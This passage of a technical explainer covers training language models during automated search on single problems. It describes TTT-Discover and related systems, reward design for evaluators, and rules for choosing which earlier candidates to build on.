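# Training a Language Model During a Search on a Single Problem: Methods, Reward-Weighted Objectives and Risks

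## What it means to train a model during a search

A large language model can propose solutions in an automated search. A program prompts the model for a better packing algorithm, a faster GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) or a mathematical object with some extreme property, scores the result, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. In most such systems, the model stays the same throughout the search. In test-time training, a training algorithm also adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) between requests, according to how well the model's recent proposals scored. The model trains on the problem being solved, and the goal is one excellent solution. The trained model is a by-product that can be deleted afterwards.

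### The discovery problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines this setting and builds its method, TTT-Discover, on that definition. A discovery problem has a text description d, which is included in every prompt. A candidate s is one proposed solution, such as the source code of a kernel. An ordinary program, called the evaluator, checks whether the candidate is valid and returns a score R(s), which is zero for invalid candidates. The score of the best solution anyone has found so far is r_sota. A discovery occurs when the search finds a candidate with R(s) > r_sota, and a wider margin makes the discovery more significant. If no earlier solution exists, an empty string is used in its place.

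In one of the test problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, the evaluator can fully verify a discovery. The whole numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets A and B of equal size, and for each k we count the pairs, with a from A and b from B, for which a − b = k. The goal is to choose the split that makes the largest of these counts as small as possible. This smallest possible value grows in proportion to n, but nobody knows the exact constant of proportion. Any suitable step function (a function made of flat pieces) that describes the density of A proves an upper bound on the constant. The candidate is therefore a list of numbers that defines such a function, and the evaluator checks that the function stays between 0 and 1 and has integral 1, then computes the bound. A valid function that gives a smaller bound than any known before is a discovery. The best human construction, with 51 pieces,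 gave 0.380927, and an AI system later reached 0.380924.

The definition covers only problems where a program can score the solutions, which excludes any that need a laboratory test or a committee's judgment. Training during a search also works best when scores vary by degrees, because a pass-or-fail check gives a nearly correct solution the same zero as a nonsensical one. TTT-Discover, as published, handles only continuous scores.

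### From independent guesses to a trained model

The simplest search is best-of-N, which sends the model the same prompt N times, scores the N results and keeps the best. Each complete output is called an attempt, or a "rollout" in the technical literature. An attempt usually contains some reasoning followed by code, from which the search program extracts a candidate. For a kernel, the code itself is the candidate, while for the Erdős problem the search program runs the code and takes the list of numbers it produces as the candidate.

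The method's weakness is that its attempts are independent. Feedback from the evaluator on earlier attempts doesn't improve later ones, so the last attempt is as unlikely to succeed as the first. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of beating the record, the chance of at least one success in 25,600 attempts, the sampling budget of a standard TTT-Discover run, is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^25,600, or about 2.5%.

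The attempts depend on one another because the search reuses earlier candidates. The search program keeps an archive of scored candidates, picks a good one as the parent, and prompts the model to improve it. A series of modest improvements can then reach a candidate that no single attempt would have produced. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system built on this idea. Each prompt contained two programs from the archive, numbered as versions in ascending order of score, followed by the header of the next version for the model to complete. People wrote the skeleton of the program, and the model rewrote only the function containing the critical logic. To keep the archive varied, FunSearch divided it into "islands" and periodically refilled the worst half of the islands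 with the best programs from the others. With about a million samples, it found, among other things, a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extended the approach from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of several hundred lines. Stronger models and prompts with more feedback reduced the number of samples from millions to thousands. AlphaEvolve lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380924.

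Both systems are frozen-model searches. The model's weights never change, and all progress is stored in the archive. The model benefits from an earlier attempt only if that attempt, or a summary of it, is in the current prompt. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) object in *ThetaEvolve* that a model in such a system cannot learn how to search from its own experience, so everything depends on how well people have designed the procedure around it. The remedy is to train the model on the attempts, which the search has already generated and scored. *PACEvolve++* (2026) points out that they are also the kind of data reinforcement learning needs, namely recent output of the model being trained. But weights are not necessarily the best place to keep the experience. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) stores strategies as text outside a fixed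 model, partly because training throughout a search is slow and expensive.

### One turn of the loop

A TTT-Discover run consists of 50 turns. Each goes as follows.

1. The search program picks eight parents from the archive, by a rule that favours high scores but leaves room for candidates it has rarely tried.
2. For each parent it builds one prompt, from the problem description and the parent, and samples 64 attempts from it. These 64 form a group.
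3. The evaluator scores all 512 candidates. On the mathematical problems the code from an attempt may run for ten minutes, and a timeout earns zero. For a kernel, the evaluator checks the output and measures the runtime.
4. The new candidates go into the archive with their scores.
5. The training algorithm makes one update to the weights from the whole batch of 512, and the next turn samples from the changed model.

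At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring candidate in the archive, whichever turn it came from. A lucky attempt in turn 12 can therefore be the final result even if the model gets worse afterwards.

As the loop repeats, the parents get better and, if training works, so does the model's ability to work from a given parent. Either improvement can raise the scores, so showing that training helped requires a comparison with the same search, using the same archive, but without the fifth step, training.

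### How the update works

Seen as a policy, a language model is a probability distribution over attempts, given a prompt. The model writes an attempt one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, with a probability for each, and the probability of the whole attempt is the product. Because this is a smooth function of the weights θ, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge them so that a particular attempt becomes more likely. Policy-gradient training takes the model's own attempts a₁ … aₙ and nudges towards or away from each:

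θ ← θ + η · (1/n) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ) is the probability of attempt i, η is a small step size, and Aᵢ is the advantage, a signed weight. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. All tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so the update does not single out the line of code that made the difference, and the model needs many attempts to learn which lines matter.

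The simplest advantage is the reward itself, the number that training derives from the evaluator's score. With this choice, the update raises the average reward, which is Σ π(a)·R(a) over all possible attempts a. Since ∇π = π·∇ log π, the gradient of this sum equals the average of R(a)·∇ log π(a), which one can estimate from samples. This doesn't require a derivative of R, so the evaluator can be a compiler, a stopwatch or a game.

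Raw rewards are a noisy signal, however. If all of them are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled attempt, though less for the poor ones. The usual solution is to subtract a baseline from each reward. *MiGrATe* (Phan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average reward of the group. For example, if four attempts have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, their mean is 0.4, so their advantages are −0.4, −0.2, 0 and +0.6. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise. On average it doesn't change the direction of the update, because probabilities sum to one and pushing all attempts up equally therefore has no effect. But a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal, since every advantage is zero.

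The average reward used as a baseline should come from attempts at the same task. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find short routes and noticed that, with one baseline for all maps, even the best possible route on a hard map could count as worse than average, so training would discourage it. The same problem arises when attempts start from different parents, which is one reason to form a group from a single parent and prompt. TTT-Discover keeps the groups but replaces the raw rewards with exponential weights that favour the highest rewards (the entropic objective).

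Many small updates can add up to a large change, and a model that changes too much may lose abilities it still needs, such as writing code that runs. A KL penalty limits this change. TTT-Discover subtracts λ · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) from the advantage of each attempt a, where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before training, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the trained model gives an attempt ten times its original probability, the deduction is about 2.3λ. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's attempts is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *ThetaEvolve* trains without a KL penalty.

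*LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual shortcut for changing a model with a hundred billion weights, which is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The method adds the product of two thin matrices, B·A, to a large weight matrix W and trains only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries. Two thin matrices of rank 32, the setting in TTT-Discover, have 262,144 between them, or one sixty-fourth as many. For the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. LoRA also suits single-problem training because the original model stays unchanged and can be reused for the next problem. It is convenient but not required. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applied TTT-Discover's objective to all the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model, on 16 high-end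 GPUs.

### Two departures from ordinary reinforcement learning

The whole loop is reinforcement learning, which means training a policy by rewarding what it does. Usually the goal is a policy that people can deploy in many situations, so the training succeeds if the policy performs well on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues identify two ways in which discovery differs from this.

The policy need not generalise beyond the problem being searched. If training on one kernel ruins the model's ability to write French, or even other kernels, the search is no worse off. Overfitting to the training problem, a common worry elsewhere in machine learning, is therefore not a fault in the policy, though it can be a fault in the solution. Unlike a deployed policy, this one also doesn't have to start each attempt from the same place, so the search can return it to whichever half-finished candidate looks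 useful.

The other, more fundamental difference is that only the best attempt counts. Suppose the record is 1.0. One policy scores 0.9 every time, and another scores 0 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 1.1 in the remaining one. Ordinary training strongly favours the first, because its average is 0.9 against 0.011, even though only the second can beat the record and will probably do so within the first hundred attempts. Most objectives have a milder form of this problem. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 may be a real breakthrough, but it raises a reward based on inverse runtime by only about 5%. A policy can therefore achieve a high average reward by repeating safe, good solutions.

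Experiments support treating the average score and the best score separately. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, trained small language models during searches for packing and routing heuristics. Nearly every training run raised the average score of the programs, but significant gains among the top 50 programs, or in the single best, took more careful tuning.

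### Where the method came from

Researchers trained neural networks on single problem instances before they did so with language models. In 2016, Bello and colleagues at Google Brain worked on the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Their small recurrent network output the cities in visiting order, and the reward was the negative length of the tour. In a method they called active search, they updated the network on a single set of cities while keeping the shortest tour it had produced so far.

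They also compared active search with plain sampling from the same pretrained network, which is the comparison that matters most for the later work. Each method generated 1.28 million tours per map. With 100 cities, the average length was 7.88 for sampling and 7.83 for active search, against an optimum of 7.77, so training closed nearly half of the remaining gap. Active search took 12,000 seconds per map and sampling took 2,640, but with a tenth of the tours active search already reached 7.87 in 1,200 seconds, slightly better than sampling's 7.88. With 50 cities, both methods reached 5.70, and at smaller budgets sampling with a well-chosen temperature (a setting for how random the output is) was a little better. Active search from random weights also worked, but needed about 25 hours for a map of 100 cities. The training objective was always the average tour length, even though the output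 was the best tour found.

In 2025 three groups applied the idea to language models. EvoTune, published by Surina and colleagues in April, alternates between a FunSearch-style search and rounds of training. It trains the model on pairs of outputs to prefer the higher-scoring one, and restarts each round from the original model to preserve variety. MiGrATe, published by Phan and colleagues in August, uses the training algorithm itself as the search. On a hard problem most fresh attempts score badly and give the update little useful signal, so MiGrATe adds some of the best past attempts and some new variations on them to each group. Phan and colleagues tested it on modest problems: guessing a hidden word from similarity scores, designing drug-like molecules, and solving grid puzzles. ThetaEvolve, published in November, applies a single model of 8 billion parameters to the open mathematical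 problems used by AlphaEvolve. Each turn uses 32 parents and makes 16 attempts from each. The training step is optional, so runs with and without it are easy to compare.

TTT-Discover, from January 2026, uses a much larger open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Yuksekgonul and colleagues regard the three earlier systems as concurrent work with the same high-level idea. They consider their own contribution to be the objective and the way they choose parents, both designed to find a single best result. Some later variants keep the model that writes the candidates fixed and train a different one. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) updates only a small model that writes guidance for the solver, and *HarnessTTT* (2026) can train a model that proposes search procedures for a fixed model to carry out.

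### Related methods with similar names

The phrase "test-time training" comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* dealt with image classifiers that fail on noisy or blurred pictures. Given one such picture, the method rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network for ten steps to predict the angle. The network then classifies the picture, and in the standard version the program discards the updated weights. The method thus already trains on an individual case and throws the result away, but it has no evaluator to score the answer itself. The training signal comes from an auxiliary task whose answer is known in advance, in the hope that layers shared with the main task improve too.

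Reinforcement learning on one example resembles training during a search, but its purpose is to improve the model's general ability. A discovery run trains on a problem whose answer nobody knows, in order to find that answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single well-chosen mathematics problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as with a training set of 1,209 problems. The model could usually solve the chosen problem before training, and its accuracy on that problem levelled off within 100 steps while its test results continued to improve.

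Another closely related method is test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on an entire test set without the answers. The model produces many outputs for each question, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every output that gives that answer receives a reward of 1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The method aims to improve the average score over many questions, but rewarding the most common answer can reinforce mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more popular through training, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. An evaluator that times a kernel or recomputes a bound ignores popularity, so it can give the highest reward in a batch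 of 512 to a candidate unlike any of the others.

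## Turning the evaluator's score into a reward

Evaluators use whatever measure suits the problem, such as runtime in microseconds, contest points or a bound on a constant. The training update depends only on how the rewards within a group differ, so the reward must distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Some attempts must also succeed at least partly, because if every kernel in a group fails to compile, there are no runtimes to compare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, compares a pass-or-fail reward to a cliff and a continuous reward to a ramp.

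### Raw scores, with zero for failure

TTT-Discover changes the evaluator's scores very little when it turns them into rewards. If a lower score is better, the reward is proportional to the inverse of the score. A candidate that fails a check gets a reward of zero. The autocorrelation inequalities in the table are like the Erdős problem in that a step function proves a bound on an unknown constant.

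| Problem | Reward | Reasons for a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap, first autocorrelation inequality | 1 / upper bound | Invalid function, or code that runs for over 10 minutes |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Lower bound | The same |
| Circle packing | Sum of the radii | Invalid packing, or code that runs for over 10 minutes |
| GPU kernels | 1 / geometric mean of runtimes on a fixed set of inputs | Wrong output or a timeout |
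| AtCoder programming contests | Score on locally generated tests | Incorrect program, over 2 seconds or over 1,024 MB of memory |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | 1 / mean squared error | Poor result on a second measure, or over 400 seconds |

The time limit is part of the reward, since a good candidate that runs too long earns the same as a broken one. ThetaEvolve allows about 350 seconds for the second autocorrelation inequality. Wang and colleagues mention this limit when they compare their bound of 0.9469 with AlphaEvolve's 0.9610, because the programs behind the strongest results often ran for hours. A tight limit can also remove most of the training signal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking a proof. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs took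 longer and too few attempts earned a valid reward.

Raw scores can also give a new record almost the same reward as earlier results. On the Erdős problem, the best human bound, 0.380927, gives a reward of 2.62517, and TTT-Discover's record of 0.380876 gives 2.62553. Suppose 63 attempts in a group land in this range and one crashes. If the update subtracts the group's average reward, the crash has an advantage of about −2.58 and the others have about +0.04, and the advantages for the human bound and the new record differ by only 0.0004. The update would mostly steer the model away from crashes. TTT-Discover can still use raw scores because it sets β separately for each group, which cancels out the scale of the rewards.

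### Penalties for different kinds of failure

ThetaEvolve gives different rewards for different failures. Its model edits the parent program by writing blocks that specify which lines to find and what to put in their place. The search program then assigns the first penalty that applies:

- −0.4 if the output contains no edit block
- −0.3 if the edits leave the program unchanged
- −0.2 if the new program produces no solution, for example because it doesn't compile, crashes or times out
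- −0.1 if it produces an invalid solution, such as a packing with overlapping circles

A valid solution keeps its score. With these penalties, a group with no valid solutions can still provide a training signal. If four invalid attempts receive −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, their average is −0.225 and their advantages are −0.175, +0.025, +0.025 and +0.125. Under TTT-Discover's rule, all four would receive a reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

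When the parent program's score is near the record, most edits lower it, so the safest output is a copy of the parent. A copy wastes an attempt in any search, but during training, a copy that kept the parent's high score would also make further copying more likely. ThetaEvolve therefore penalises any program that is identical, apart from comments, to one already in the archive. Checking only against the parent would miss copies of other successful programs, which the model may memorise from earlier prompts.

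Avoiding malformed or repeated output is not enough to make progress, however. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the third autocorrelation inequality, where smaller bounds are better. They gave a reward of 1 to any output that avoided the two largest penalties, whether or not the program worked. The average result was 1.678, about the same as the 1.677 from a search without training, and the best run reached only 1.674, compared with 1.612 without training. Training on the actual scores gave an average of 1.641 and a best of 1.605, using a third as many turns as the search without training.

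### Stretching a narrow range

On the second autocorrelation inequality, useful candidates score between about 0.90 and 0.96. An improvement from 0.940 to 0.945 is then tiny beside the gap of more than 1.1 between either score and a crash at −0.2. ThetaEvolve can stretch the range of valid scores with a shaping function. The user chooses a lower bound L, an upper bound U and an exponent α, and the reward for a score s is

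reward = 3 · [clip((s − L) / (U − L), 0, 1)]^α

Here "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If lower scores are better, the numerator is U − s. Penalties stay as they are, so the factor of 3 also widens the gap between good solutions and failures.

For the second inequality, L is 0.91, U is 0.96 and α is 1. A score of 0.940 becomes 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, which gives a reward of 1.8, and 0.945 becomes 0.7, which gives 2.1. A difference of 0.005 in score has become a difference of 0.3 in reward, and the reward for a crash is 2.0 below that for 0.940. But clipping is a drawback in a search for records, because every score above 0.96 gets the maximum reward of 3. In the update, a score that beat AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 would have had the same reward as one that just missed it, although the archive would still rank the two correctly.

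An exponent above 1 rewards progress near the record more than progress far from it. For the third inequality, Wang and colleagues used L = 1.4557, U = 3.2 and α = 3 with their 8-billion-parameter model. Lowering the bound by 0.05 from 2.40 then adds 0.06 to the reward, while the same improvement adds 0.15 from 1.90 and 0.24 from 1.55. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared these settings with L = 1.5, U = 2.5 and α = 1, which add 0.15 for that improvement anywhere in the range.

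| Model and reward | Average bound | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no training | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| 1.5B, α = 3 | 1.6535 | 1.6231 |
| 1.5B, α = 1 | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |
| 8B, no training | 1.5491 | 1.5084 |
| 8B, α = 3 | 1.5210 | 1.4930 |

With the larger model's settings, the small model still improved on average, but its best bound, which is the result that counts, was worse than without training. The proposed explanation is that α = 3 is too aggressive for a model that starts so far from the record. After 20 turns the small model had reached only 1.8 to 2.0, while the large one was already at 1.53 to 1.57. The arithmetic above supports this explanation for the earliest turns, but by 1.90 the two settings reward progress equally. The experiment changed L, U and α together, so we can't tell which of them mattered, and it didn't include training on an unshaped reward.

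Wang and colleagues advise first running the search without training, then choosing L, U and α based on the scores it produces. When tuning these values isn't feasible, they recommend α = 1 and a narrow range. The range should still extend beyond the best score one hopes to reach, because otherwise clipping will leave the last improvements with no additional reward.

### When the evaluator can only pass or fail

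A shaping function can't help if the score takes only two values. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a programming problem may count as solved only if the program passes every test. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 94% chance that all 64 attempts in a group fail, and a 60% chance that all 512 in a turn fail. If all 512 fail, the turn provides nothing to train on. The training code in *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later method related to TTT-Discover, discards groups with identical rewards and skips the update if no group is left.

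A search on a single problem ends at the first success. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that ordinary reinforcement learning on one pass-or-fail question is no better than best-of-N sampling, because the reward provides no information until the model has found a solution.

Several methods for training on hard questions avoid this by using the known answer. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites a question in an easier format with the same answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from a failed attempt and a reference solution. Neither method suits a discovery problem, because nobody has the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wrote that the most important direction for future work is problems with sparse or binary rewards and problems that no program can verify.

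### Training on variants of the problem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one existing way to keep learning when every attempt at a problem fails. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, trains on easier or related theorems when it can't prove the original one. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

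A language model first writes the variants, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs. Some variants simplify or generalise the target theorem, and others are proposed lemmas or analogous problems. A program adds more by systematically changing the theorem's assumptions or conclusion. Lean filters out variants with invalid syntax. Promising variants become starting points for further variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

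A copy of the general prover then trains on the target and its variants together. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next steps of a proof, and a tree search explores where they lead. The prover tries to prove or disprove each statement, so a false variant can be useful too. The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, learning to reproduce their steps and to estimate how many steps remain. The scheduler favours statements that the prover solves only some of the time, and it stops work on a target and its variants once the prover has proved the target.

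Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Search with fixed weights, using 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips per problem, solved 43.7% of the Olympiad problems and 39.4% of the Putnam problems. Test-time training with 500 TPU days per problem raised these to 58.3% and 56.1%. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used test-time training to solve three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days for each. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. This was also the weakest subject among the past Olympiad problems, with 20.3% solved, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

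These gains came with a thousand times as much computation, so they can't be attributed to training alone. A 360-fold increase in the fixed-weight search, from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on Putnam. It is unknown whether that trend would have continued, but if it had, another 1,000-fold increase in search alone would have added about 12 and 13 points, not far below the 14.6 and 16.7 gained with training.

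*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to programming problems, without using the target's own evaluator during training. One LoRA adapter turns an 8-billion-parameter model into a proposer, which generates related problems and reference programs that solve them. Running a reference program on test inputs gives the expected outputs, which are used to check solutions automatically. A second adapter, the solver, receives a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. If the solver succeeds on a fraction r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2·|r − ½|. The proposer therefore receives 1 for a problem solved half the time, 0.5 for one solved a quarter of the time, and 0 for one always or never solved. This steers it towards problems on which the solver's results vary most.

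This training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without any evaluator for the target. However, every target was a problem that the original model had solved at least once in 512 attempts, and the method stopped helping when that model almost never succeeded. A discovery problem may well be one that the model almost never solves. *POPE* (2026) reports that when a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the strategies it learned on the easy ones did not guide its learning on the hard ones.

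### Learning from error messages

A failed program often comes with more information than a zero, such as an error message or the input that caused the crash. Hübotter and colleagues use this text to train on a question the model has never solved. After a failed attempt, the training program shows the same model the question together with the feedback, and calculates how likely each token of the attempt now is. The advantage of a token is

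log [π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question)]

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the attempt. If the error message makes a token half as likely, its advantage is about −0.69. Training can thus discourage the particular piece of code that caused the failure instead of the whole attempt.

The method was tested on nine very hard programming questions, on each of which the original model had less than a 3% chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, training found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a fixed model that received the earlier feedback in its prompt. After 321 attempts, training solved one question that neither of the other methods solved. On 19 somewhat easier questions, its lead over independent sampling was smaller, at 78% to 72.3%. Both sets are small and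 include only questions that at least one of the three methods solved, so the results reveal little about problems that none of them can solve. The method also needs a model that can recognise its mistakes from the feedback. In ordinary training over many questions, it did worse than standard reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

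## Choosing which earlier attempts to build on

Each new attempt is meant to improve on an earlier program, called its parent. Choosing parents also means choosing training data, because the model trains on the prompts that contain them. The reward then determines which attempts the update makes more likely. The simplest policies start every attempt from the same initial program or from the best candidate so far, but both have drawbacks.

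### Starting from scratch every time

In TTT-Discover, the prompt, reasoning and final code of each attempt must fit within 32,768 tokens, which limits how far one attempt can develop an idea. Giving the model an earlier candidate as a parent in effect makes the attempt longer, because the model continues the work of earlier attempts.

Wang and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. Suppose an excellent program is ten improvements away from the initial one, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of making each improvement when it sees the result of the previous one. Without a shortcut, a single attempt has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making all ten. A search that saves each intermediate program needs about ten attempts per improvement, or about 100 in total. The argument is informal, and it assumes that a chain of manageable steps exists and that the evaluator scores each step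 higher than the last.

Training alone doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model that always started from the initial program, a setup they call a static environment. It did much worse than the same training with an archive, and worse even than a frozen model searching with an archive. The arithmetic above suggests that this is because the excellent program almost never appears among the samples, so the update can almost never reward it. The model gets better at making the first few improvements to a weak program, but it gets no training in improving a strong one. With an archive, training can raise the chance of success at every step, and these gains multiply. If the chance at each of the ten steps rises from 10% to 20%, the chance of completing the whole chain rises about a thousandfold. TTT-Discover's kernel search likewise made almost no progress when it trained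 without reusing candidates.

### Always starting from the best

A greedy search, which always expands the best candidate, can get stuck. In a circle-packing problem, for example, every small change to a good layout may lower its score, while a layout that scores worse now could eventually be improved enough to overtake it. A greedy search never returns to the second layout. If the search also trains the model, all 512 attempts in a turn come from the same prompt, which can narrow the range of attempts further than the weight updates alone.

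*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes another evolutionary search with a frozen model, compares these policies on circle packing. Always using the initial program gave the slowest progress, and always using the best program was better. The best results came from choosing parents at random, with probabilities that depended on their scores and how many offspring they already had.

### TTT-Discover's rule

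TTT-Discover calculates a priority for every candidate in the archive and expands those with the highest priorities. The formula is adapted from PUCT, a rule that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. For a candidate s, it is

priority(s) = Q(s) + c · (R_max − R_min) · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

The first term estimates how good the results of expanding s could be, and the rest is a bonus for candidates that the search has rarely expanded.

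- Q(s) is the highest reward among the children of s, meaning the candidates that attempts produced from it. If the search has never expanded s, Q(s) is its own reward.
- P(s) depends on the rank of s. With N candidates in the archive, the best has weight N, the next N − 1, and so on down to 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives P.
- n(s) is the number of times the search has expanded s or any of its descendants.
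- T is the total number of expansions so far.
- R_max − R_min is the range of rewards in the archive, which puts the bonus on the same scale as the rewards.
- c sets the strength of the bonus. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used c = 1 on all their problems.

For example, an archive might hold three candidates, A, B and C. The search has expanded A (reward 1.0) once, producing B (0.8) and C (0.5). So T is 1, the reward range is 0.5, and the bonus is 0.5 · P · √2 / (1 + n).

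| Candidate | Reward | Q | P | n | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The search expands B next, even though A has the higher reward. The search has already expanded A, so A's Q is now the best reward that resulted, 0.8, rather than A's own reward. B has the same Q but gets a larger bonus because the search hasn't expanded it yet.

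Now suppose that expanding B adds one candidate, D, with a reward of 0.9. D has a priority of 1.16, so the search expands it next. A's priority falls to 0.92, because expanding B also counts as a visit to its ancestor A, while D's reward improves only the Q of its direct parent, B. The search therefore tends to continue along a successful line instead of returning to where that line began.

The bonus shrinks during a run. Each expansion adds at most two candidates to the archive, so after T expansions the archive holds about 2T candidates and the best one has a P of about 1/T. If the search hasn't expanded that candidate, its bonus is about 1/√T of the reward range. This is 35% after the first turn's eight expansions and 5% by the last turn.

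A bonus of 5% of the reward range can be large compared with the differences in reward between the leading candidates. A TTT-Discover run on the Erdős problem starts from nearly flat functions with values around 0.5, which prove a bound of roughly 0.5 and so earn a reward of about 2.0, while the record earns 2.626. The range is therefore about 0.6 and the bonus about 0.03, which is about eighty times the difference in reward between the best human bound and the record. The choice among the leading candidates then depends mainly on how often the search has already expanded each one.

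### What stays in the archive

TTT-Discover trains on all 64 candidates from each parent but keeps only the best two. Without this limit, one good parent could fill the top ranks with dozens of similar programs. If the archive exceeds 1,000 candidates, TTT-Discover drops those with the lowest rewards but never the initial seeds. A standard run adds at most 8 × 2 × 50 = 800 candidates, so it exceeds the limit only if it starts with more than 200 seeds.

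The program also spreads each turn's eight parents across different lines of descent. After picking a candidate, it excludes all of that candidate's ancestors and descendants for the rest of the turn. If it were choosing two parents from the table above, it would take B, skip A because A is B's ancestor, and then take C.

The rule differs from the version in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For Q, AlphaZero uses the average result of a move, whereas TTT-Discover uses the best result, because one record among 63 failures is a success. AlphaZero's P comes from a neural network trained to predict good moves, which TTT-Discover replaces with the ranking by reward. TTT-Discover adds each visit to the counts of all the ancestors, while AlphaZero counts visits to each move separately. To keep parallel searches apart, TTT-Discover excludes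 whole lineages, and AlphaZero temporarily lowers the value of moves already being examined.

### A database with islands

ThetaEvolve uses an evolutionary database instead of a formula. It is based on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with OpenEvolve's default of 70. The programs are divided among ten islands, and a new program joins its parent's island. Each island has a grid whose cells correspond to features such as the program's complexity and how much it differs from others. A new program takes an empty cell, or replaces the existing one if it has a higher score. A long, unusual program therefore competes only with similar programs, and can survive even if a short one scores better. The system periodically copies a few of the best programs to neighbouring islands. It draws parents more often from an elite group of 1,000 high-scoring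 programs, and deletes the lowest-scoring programs when the database is full.

To test the effect of database size, Wang and colleagues ran searches with a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model and databases of 70, 1,000 and 10,000 programs. They used two problems, circle packing and one about matrix determinants. For the first 20,000 or so generated programs, small databases could make faster progress because the search returned to its best programs more often. After that, the small database improved little, and the larger ones overtook it. The largest database discards nothing for lack of space until it has taken in about 10,000 programs. The experiment also changed the size of the elite group and, for the smallest database, the number of islands, so the benefit of a larger database may not come from capacity alone.

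The structure of the database seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues replaced the islands and the grid with a single list ranked by score, and trained the same small model on circle packing. The average result over three runs fell from 2.35 to 2.05, and the best run with the list was worse than the worst run with the full database. A frozen-model search with the full database had averaged 2.03 after 200 turns, so in this experiment switching to the ranked list removed nearly all the benefit of training.

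### How much the rule matters

A much larger comparison found weaker evidence for elaborate rules. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures with four frozen models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million attempts. They started with a greedy baseline that always expands the best program, then added the components of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search one at a time.

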